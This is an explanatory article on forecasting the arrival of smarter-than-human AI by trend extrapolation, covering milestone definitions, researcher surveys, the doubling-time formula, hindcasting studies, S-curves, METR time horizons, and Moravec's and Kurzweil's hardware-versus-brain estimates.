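# Can trend extrapolation forecast the arrival of smarter-than-human AI?

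## What is being forecast, and how an extrapolation yields a date

To date a future event by trend extrapolation, a forecaster takes a quantity that has been measured for some years, extends its curve, and finds the year in which the curve reaches a chosen level. Since the 1980s, writers on artificial intelligence have used this method to estimate when machines will surpass human intelligence. They have extrapolated the speed of computer chips, the computation used to train models, the errors models make, their test scores and, more recently, the length of the tasks they can finish. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes "timeline" as the field's word for such an estimate, whatever method produced it.

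Whether trend extrapolation works matters a good deal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes beyond human-level AI, notes that extending the past decade's growth through the next one gives forecasts that resemble science fiction. It also considers a less dramatic possibility, that AI will be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet and slow enough for societies to adapt.

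### The event and its stand-ins

Smarter-than-human AI means AI that outperforms the best people in nearly every field of intellectual work. A machine that matches an average accountant and an average chemist does not qualify, nor does a program that beats every human at chess but can do little else. Forecasters usually predict the date of a milestone that is easier to define or check instead.

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI (many people read the initials as "human-level"). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined it as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and later surveys kept that definition. It is stricter than "smarter-than-human AI" in that the machines must be cheaper than people and must master tasks such as plumbing and surgery, which a smarter-than-human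 AI need not do. It may be looser in that it compares machines with human workers, not explicitly with the best of them. The survey's later organisers told respondents to ignore jobs that require being human, such as jury service, and to judge whether the machines would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a forecasting exercise open to the public, defines HLMI more narrowly as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, so physical work such as plumbing is excluded.

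Forecasting platforms, where users post probabilities and the site combines them, need criteria that a referee can apply. Metaculus' long-running question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) uses four tasks that at least some humans can complete, as summarised in the blog post *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*. One is a two-hour Turing test, in which judges ask hard questions by text, image and audio and try to identify the computer. Another requires a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model car. Metaculus also has a question on a weaker "general AI", with tests such as exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* on less than the equivalent of 100 hours' play. A system could pass all of these tests and still do worse research than a good graduate student, or surpass every living physicist and still fail to assemble the model car.

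The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more economic test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This comes closer to smarter-than-human AI, though a system could meet the definition without outperforming the top tenth of professionals. The institute's standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters predicts when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which is slightly different from when it will first exist.

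Two further milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as a system good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. This milestone covers a single occupation, but it matters to forecasters because they expect such a system to build its successors quickly. The other milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is equivalent to smarter-than-human AI.

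Other people forecast when AI will have particular consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, lists several events that people have in mind when they give a timeline, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Under a loose enough definition, some think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in a Cybernews survey of 103 people in October 2026, 22.3% said that AGI, meaning roughly the level of a well-trained human over a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists, and 5.9% said the same of superintelligence. These percentages are rough because the sample is small. A date for "AGI" means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

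### Two nearly identical events, 56 years apart

The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by decades, even when the milestones look alike. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, who answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2042, and the automation of every occupation an even chance by 2098.

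Machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation ought to arrive at almost the same time, because occupations consist of tasks. The survey counts an occupation as fully automatable when machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a gap of about 70 years between the two forecasts in the previous round, which they called surprising. They did not know the cause but suggested several possibilities. Only the HLMI question, which concerns tasks, told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job likely to be among the last to go, so respondents already had concrete difficulties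 in mind. Some may also have taken "occupation" to involve more physical work, or have estimated when machines would be adopted, despite the question's wording.

Smaller differences in wording also affect the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years with the first wording and in 34 years with the second.

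Two published dates may differ because the forecasters disagree about AI, because they are forecasting different events, or only because they answered different questions. An extrapolation has an advantage over a survey answer here, because its author has to state the quantity, the curve and the level, and others can dispute each one.

### The argument in four premises

Every extrapolation of this kind, whichever quantity it uses, has the same structure:

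1. A certain quantity has grown regularly.
2. It will go on growing that way.
3. At a certain level of the quantity, smarter-than-human AI exists.
4. Nothing that the quantity leaves out decides the date.

If all four hold, smarter-than-human AI will exist by about the time the curve reaches that level.

The premises need different kinds of support. Records can largely settle whether a quantity grew regularly, although the forecaster still chooses the first year of the series and which machines or models to count. The claim that growth will continue is an inference from the past, and its strength depends on knowing what drove the growth.

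The premise about the level, or threshold, is harder to support, because nobody has yet observed smarter-than-human AI and measured the quantity at that point. Forecasters therefore borrow a threshold from elsewhere, such as estimates of how much computation a human brain performs or how long a human expert needs for a demanding project. The calculation gives the latest arrival date if the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for smarter-than-human AI, the earliest if it is necessary but not sufficient, and the date itself only if it is both. Forecasters do not always specify in their publications which kind of threshold they mean.

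The last premise is that the measured curves cover everything that determines the date. Someone can accept that computers will reach a certain speed in a certain year, and that a well-written program on such a computer would be smarter than any human, but still deny the date because nobody will have written the program by then. On this rival view, the date depends on software, or on ideas no one has had yet, which the curves do not track. Another rival view holds that humans will pass the present level of intelligence by joining their brains to computers so closely that the combined system thinks as one. This view questions the assumption that machines will overtake an unchanged humanity.

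### The quantities

Many of the curves concern computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Comparing a computer with a working brain requires a rate, FLOP/s, which is the number of operations performed each second. The computation used to train a model is a total, so it is given in FLOP.

In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. If 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 FLOP/s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the training compute is 10,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Doubling the number of chips, their speed or the length of the run would double the training compute.

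Other curves track performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models released years apart. Benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 100% are awkward to extrapolate. Extending the curve to 100% gives a date for when a system will get full marks, but the forecaster needs a separate argument that such a system is smarter than humans at anything beyond the test. This is partly why some forecasters prefer quantities without an upper limit.

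### From a curve to a date

For a quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year, the calculation is short. Such a quantity has a fixed doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. (A quantity that quadruples every year has a doubling time of six months.) The forecaster counts how many doublings separate the present level from the threshold and multiplies by the doubling time:

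**date = now + doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)**

The logarithm to base 2 is the count of doublings. Log₂ of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

If the threshold is 1,000 times the present level and the doubling time is one year, the event is about 10 years away. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so log₂ of 1,000 is just under 10. The table gives the wait in years for this and some similar cases.

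| Threshold, as a multiple of the present level | Doubling time 6 months | Doubling time 1 year | Doubling time 2 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 10,000 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |

If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster supposed, the wait in the one-year case grows by only 3.3 years, from 10.0 to 13.3. This largely explains the method's appeal. A forecaster can be badly wrong about what smarter-than-human AI requires and still predict its arrival to within a few years, as long as growth is fast and steady. An error in measuring the present level has the same effect, because the formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the present level.

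An error in the doubling time shifts the date more. If the quantity doubles every two years instead of every year, the wait grows from 10 years to 20. This error also grows with the distance to the threshold. A threshold that is ten times higher always adds 3.3 doublings, but a doubling time that is 20% too short makes the forecast wait 20% too short, which is a few months for an event two years away and several years for one that is decades off. The two errors also compound. With both the higher threshold and the slower doubling, the wait is 26.6 years, which is 16.6 more than the original 10, while the separate errors add up to only 13.3.

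The formula also shows how strange the 56-year gap in the survey is. With a one-year doubling time, 56 extra years allow 56 extra doublings, so the threshold would have to be about 7 × 10^16 times higher for nearly the same event. The researchers can hardly have arrived at 2098 by extending a curve that doubles every year or so.

### The shape of the curve

The formula assumes exponential growth, in which the quantity is multiplied by the same factor each year. Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while in faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time shrinks.

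Suppose a quantity is 1 today and will be 2 in a year, and we want to know when it will reach 1,000. If growth is linear, it will take 999 years. If growth is exponential, it will take about 10. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it will take about six and a half years, and if each takes 10% more, about 16. All four curves have the same values today and in a year. thezvi makes the same point about forecasts for 2027, that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can dramatically change when things happen.

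The accelerating curve also passes every finite level within 10 years, because its doublings take 1 year, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and these intervals never add up to more than 10 years. No physical quantity can grow without limit in a finite time, so anyone who extends such a curve has to say what will eventually slow its growth, and whether that will happen before or after it reaches the threshold.

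Whether a linear extrapolation is more cautious than an exponential one depends on the scale. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line, which gave a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. An exponential fitted to developers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, but it tracked a different quantity. A count of doublings rises linearly while the thing that doubles grows exponentially, so readers learn little from the word "linear" until the forecaster names the units.

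## When a past trend is evidence about the future

The case for expecting a trend to continue is strongest when someone understands its cause. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of aircraft falls as manufacturers build more of them, and the usual explanation is that people learn by making things. If that is right, a forecaster knows that slower growth in production would slow the trend. Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters apply to many technologies, is only the observation that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Without a cause, forecasters can't tell from the law when to stop relying on it. The case is weakest when a forecaster draws a line through a few points they chose, because a different starting year gives a different slope.

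### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with records 10 to 39 years long. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting each law to the data before a chosen past year, forecasting the later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this from other starting years. Hindcasting is harder to pass than a test of how well a law fits past data. One of the six laws, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

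Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. For both, errors grew steadily in forecasts for years further ahead. When error is measured as the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and actual cost, its square root rose by about 0.025 for each additional year.

The two laws performed alike because production of almost every technology in the sample grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost also falls by 20% every three years, which is Moore's law. If production began doubling more often, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the old rate under Moore's. It is similarly unclear whether an AI measure that improved while developers' spending grew exponentially was tracking time or spending.

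Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, so using it to forecast a date also requires a forecast of production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested the law's forecasts on past data, but treated future cumulative production as known, which a real forecaster cannot do.

### How far off a forecast should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They used the logarithm of cost, y, because a constant percentage fall in cost is a constant step in its logarithm. Each year y changes by a fixed drift, μ, plus a random shock, n:

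**yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ**

In a random walk with drift, each year's cost starts from the previous year's and changes by a constant drift plus a random shock. The drift is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks, roughly their typical size. Because each year builds on the last, a bad year raises the cost permanently. Fitting a line through all the years instead treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the trend.

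A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average. To forecast τ years ahead, he starts from the latest value and adds the estimated drift τ times. There are two sources of error:

- **New shocks.** The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute τK² to the expected squared error.
- **A wrong drift.** The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which multiplies its square by τ², so this contributes τ²K²/m.

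The sum is K²(τ + τ²/m). The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, which adds a correction. With K̂ for the estimate, the exact formula is:

**expected value of (error / K̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

New shocks are the larger source of error in a forecast until its horizon, τ, exceeds the length of the data record, m. Beyond that point, error in the estimated slope (the drift) is larger, so the forecast's accuracy depends mainly on having the slope right.

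For transistors, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. If a forecaster has 10 yearly changes and looks 10 years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 10 + 100/10 = 20. Multiplying this by the correction, 9/7, gives 25.7. The square root of 25.7 is 5.07, and multiplying that by 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.22 in the logarithm of cost. The forecast is that cost will fall nearly 150-fold, and the typical error is a factor of about 3.4 (e to the power 1.22).

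Dividing this by the yearly drift converts it into an error in the date of 1.22 / 0.50, or about 2.4 years. The same calculation for solar panels shows that a better forecast of cost can give a worse forecast of the date.

| | Drift per year | K | Typical error in cost after 10 years | Typical error in date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 3.4 | 2.4 years |
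| Solar panels | −0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 2.1 | 7.6 years |

How well a trend can date a future event depends on the size of the shocks relative to the drift. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster tended to have larger shocks, so faster improvement does not automatically make the date easier to forecast.

They tested the model on 53 technologies, making 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They explained this by assuming that shocks carry over from one year to the next, and after they tuned one number to account for it, the model matched the errors well at nearly every forecast length. Doubling the squared error multiplies the typical error by √2, which makes the errors in date about 3.4 years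 for transistors and 10.8 years for solar panels.

The result is encouraging for trend forecasters, with two reservations. First, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though the data at that range were thin. Second, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They judged improvement on the full record, including years that a forecaster partway through it could not have seen. The sample will therefore have excluded some technologies whose progress failed, so the hindcasts probably understate the risk that a promising trend ends.

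### S-curves

Much growth that looks exponential turns out to follow an S-curve, or sigmoid. In the most common form, the logistic curve, growth is almost exponential at first. The amount added in each period peaks at an inflection point halfway to a ceiling, then shrinks as the curve levels off.

A ceiling on growth hardly affects the early values. Suppose a quantity is 1 today and at first doubles about once a year. With a ceiling L, its value after t years is L / (1 + (L − 1)/2ᵗ).

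| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 | 999 |

After five years the three values are within about 3% of one another, so a modest measurement error would hide the difference. But the quantity reaches a threshold of 5,000 after 12.3 years with no ceiling, after 13.3 years with the higher ceiling, and never with the lower one.

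A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so three perfect measurements would determine the curve. But a little noise can make those numbers very uncertain, as *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) found that a fit to points from before the inflection may fail completely or give very wide error ranges. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) similarly concluded that S-curves in general often fit past data impressively well but forecast poorly unless the data run from before the inflection to after it.

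Researchers disagree about whether AI capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR fitted an exponential to these horizons and reported that an S-curve would have its inflection far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the inflection in June 2025, which had already passed. Their curve fits the raw horizons more closely than METR's exponential does, but METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, and a fit to raw values depends mostly on the few longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

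Ge and colleagues' more detailed model multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for reasoning, meaning training it to work through problems in steps. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. Ray Kurzweil's hardware forecasts rely on a new S-curve taking over each time an old one flattens. In Ge and colleagues' model, growth ends unless another breakthrough arrives, and they accept that no one can tell from the data whether one will.

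In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reproduced METR's chart up to its last point, Claude Mythos in May 2026, and did not dispute that growth had been exponential. Their projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the charted data end about two months before the two projections diverge.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's data about equally well, but the forecast dates depend on the curve. For reaching a horizon of one month, the average dates from three of the curves ranged from November 2027 to September 2028. For a horizon of 125 years of human work, they ranged from December 2029 to July 2032. The fourth curve, which levels off, almost never reached either horizon.

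### Breaks in the trend

A trend can also jump or change its slope. AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

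AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. It lists 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them of a century or more. Many occurred in trends too irregular to extrapolate. Only ten events caused a jump of a century or more that also clearly departed from the earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained such a jump.

The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, large clear jumps averaged about one per thousand years of each trend, or about a 2% chance in 20 years, though some records have long early stretches with few jumps, which lower that average. The researchers found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won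 the 2012 ImageNet competition. However, they had only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

Anyone watching the right quantity could have foreseen some of the jumps. Intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a missile has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance at all, and that rockets were improving faster than planes. Somebody could have predicted the jump by tracking rockets, but not by extending the curve for planes. Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee because they drew on a source of energy that physicists had only recently discovered. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first atomic bombs were around 4,500 times as powerful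 as TNT.

Jumps make an extrapolated date too late. The study did not count stalls, which make the date too early, but Grace's examples include some. The size of British warships followed an accelerating curve that pointed to ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, appeared roughly a decade before that date, and on many measures no one built a larger ship for some forty years.

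Changes of slope are a more common problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared candidate curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, much as in hindcasting. It found strong evidence of acceleration, apparently due to reasoning models, in three of its four measures of AI capability, including METR's time horizons. After such a change, a forecaster has to choose between fitting the long record and fitting only the recent part. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors shrank as they used more years of data, up to 16, which favours the long record, but only if the underlying drift has stayed the same.

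### From cost curves to AI

These tests give fair support to forecasting an AI measure a year or two ahead, and much less to forecasting it a decade ahead. METR's series goes back about seven years, to 2019. Farmer and Lafond's formula, applied to seven yearly changes, gives a typical error about three times as large for a ten-year forecast as for a two-year forecast, even if the drift never changes.

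Their data also had a simpler unit. A dollar per watt means much the same at any price, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate based on a particular task set. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Someone who extends the curve may predict the next horizon correctly but still misjudge how much more capable the model is.

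The hindcasts tested only whether past costs predict later costs. Even for solar power, Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of panels in detail but treated the question of when solar electricity would become cheaper than its rivals separately. The answer also depends on installation, interest rates and storage, and they lacked consistent records for the costs beyond the panels. They calculated the probability that solar would overtake a hypothetical competitor, but for real competitors they gave only a rough estimate of 10 to 20 years. A forecaster of smarter-than-human AI has to supply the threshold as well as the missing factors, and success at predicting the cost of transistors is no evidence that either is right.

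## Matching computer hardware to the brain

The oldest extrapolation of this kind takes its threshold from the human brain. It has three premises:

1. A computer that performs a certain number of operations a second could do what the brain does.
2. Computers that people can afford will reach that speed in a certain year.
3. Human-level AI will follow soon after.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that a machine with human-level intelligence would necessarily surpass human intelligence, because machines can copy to one another whatever one of them has learned, and electronic circuits run millions of times faster than neurons.

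### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing. He took it from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

- The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, signalling edges and movement in each, about ten times a second.
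- A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
- Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the comparison only weakly supports his estimate.

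The estimate rose over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalled how his forecasts had changed:

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine | When the hardware would exist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

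The date is more than forty years later in the last row than in the first, largely because Moravec stopped expecting anyone to pay for an expensive machine. He wrote in 1998 that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of inexpensive people were available.

The date forecast in 1998 follows from the doubling formula. AI programs could use about 500 MIPS that year, so 100 million MIPS was 17.6 doublings away. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Those rates give arrival dates of 2033, 2024 and 2016, respectively. His own forecast of the 2020s implies a doubling time between the slowest and fastest of these.

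He supported the third premise, that AI would follow the hardware, with a historical argument. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. He argued that the field stagnated because the computers it used did not get faster. Once the power available to researchers began doubling yearly, machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country. Chess programs, which companies had supplied with large computers the whole time, had improved steadily.

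This is decent evidence that faster hardware helps, though chess depends on raw search speed more than most intellectual work does. It doesn't show that hardware was the only thing missing. Moravec's own adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

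Kurzweil claimed to explain why the trend Moravec extrapolated would continue. In what he called the law of accelerating returns, he argued that each stage of an evolutionary process, including technology, produces better tools for making the next stage, so progress speeds up. For example, engineers use current computers to design new ones. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds up its progress further.

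Kurzweil put this into a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power a fixed sum buys. V is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to V, which together give ordinary exponential growth. He then let spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too:

**growth of W per year = constant × N × V**

Now the percentage growth rate rises every year, a pattern he called double exponential. This acceleration depends on both of the model's assumptions, that a unit of computing power always adds as much knowledge as before, however hard the remaining problems are, and that spending can keep growing exponentially.

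Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend continued as electromechanical calculators were replaced by relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepted that every technology follows an S-curve, and he expected chips to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, and that three-dimensional circuits would be next.

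Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. According to his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and ten billion times as much around 2049.

Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected researchers to get the software largely by scanning the brain and copying its methods. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen attacked that step in 2011. The need for software helps explain why Kurzweil's best-known date for human-level AI falls a few years after his date for the hardware. As *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, he has repeatedly predicted an AI that can do everything any human can by 2029. He predicts the Singularity for 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging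 with machines. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his sequel to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil applied the law to far more than computers. He wrote that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Measuring such a rate requires deciding which events count.

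Some of the charts in *The Singularity Is Near* draw on 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. Modis (2024) explains in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that he treated all 28 as equally important. He defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the wait until the next one, so a milestone with half the wait adds twice the complexity. The rising curve therefore shows only the inverse of the gaps between dates on a list. People who remember recent events better than remote ones will list more of the recent ones, which shortens the gaps and makes the curve rise.

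The dates are also uncertain. Modis's original list dates the domestication of fire, averaged with other events, to 325,000 years ago, while *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dates it to 700,000 years ago.

An exponential and an S-curve fitted the 28 milestones about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point. But the exponential implied five more milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve implied that the next would come in 2033. Modis saw none of the five and took this as evidence against Kurzweil. He has since decided that the emergence of AI in 2023 was a milestone comparable to the internet, and his updated curve puts the next one around 2050–2052.

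By his own count, one milestone had arrived by 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve predicted. The exponential did worse, since it predicted five by 2021. But someone who counted the smartphone or gene editing as milestones would judge the two curves differently, so the milestones can't be used to forecast a date for anything.

The historian Michael Bess raises another difficulty in *Appendix L*. If technical progress doubles in 14 years, again in seven, and so on, the schedule soon becomes absurd. Doublings that shorten this quickly would carry progress past every finite level within 28 years. This counts against reading the schedule literally, but it does not refute the double exponential, which, as Kurzweil stressed, climbs steeply but stays finite at every date.

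### Does computing power level off?

Modis also objected to the computing trend itself. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) argued that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, and that a chain of S-curves levels off too, because it follows a larger S-curve. For instance, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and then there were none left to find. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow at most eightfold more before reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s.

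In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that he had made the same point about S-curves in his book. He argued that his law covered only basic measures of information technology, so Modis's examples of road deaths and economic output were irrelevant, as was the number of transistors on a chip. He considered calculations per second per constant dollar the right measure, and it had shown no slowdown up to 2008, where his chart ended. He accepted that physics sets a limit but put it trillions of times higher.

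Modis's ceiling was too low. Intel's Poulson, the newest chip on his chart, has 3.1 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many, although it is a different kind of processor. Both men accept that growth will stop eventually, but the forecast depends on whether it stops before computers reach the threshold. We can't determine that from the general rule that exponentials end.

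Kurzweil's preferred measure allows a direct test, because he published the formula for his curve:

**calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

For 2020 the formula gives about 10^15. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, reported in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip that year, performed up to about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost about $10,000. At that price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of the forecast and the level the formula gives for 2013. Gaming chips offer more arithmetic per dollar and would close part of the gap.

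The shortfall is clearer for 2023, when $1,000 was supposed to buy a whole brain's worth of computing power. The H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. It would have had to cost about $50 for Kurzweil's forecast to come true, but it sold for tens of thousands of dollars.

Speed per dollar doubled about 12 times in 20 years, or once every 20 months, measured from the formula's value for 2000 to the V100. Kurzweil's curve required 19 doublings. Exponential growth continued through a change of hardware from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, much as he had predicted, but the acceleration that his early date depended on did not continue.

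Moravec's more modest hardware forecast has held up better than Kurzweil's. If speed per dollar doubles every two years from the V100's level, $1,000 will buy Moravec's 10^14 operations a second in about 2027, within his deadline, but Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 only in about 2042.

### How fast is the brain?

All these dates rest on an estimate of what the brain does. Carlsmith reviewed the evidence and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), his summary of the review, compares several methods:

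| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
| --- | --- |
| Model the signals between neurons, and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scale up image-recognition networks, as a stand-in for part of the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Compare the brain's internal communication with that of supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
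| Divide the brain's 20 watts by the minimum energy an ordinary FLOP needs | About 7 × 10^21, as a rough upper limit |

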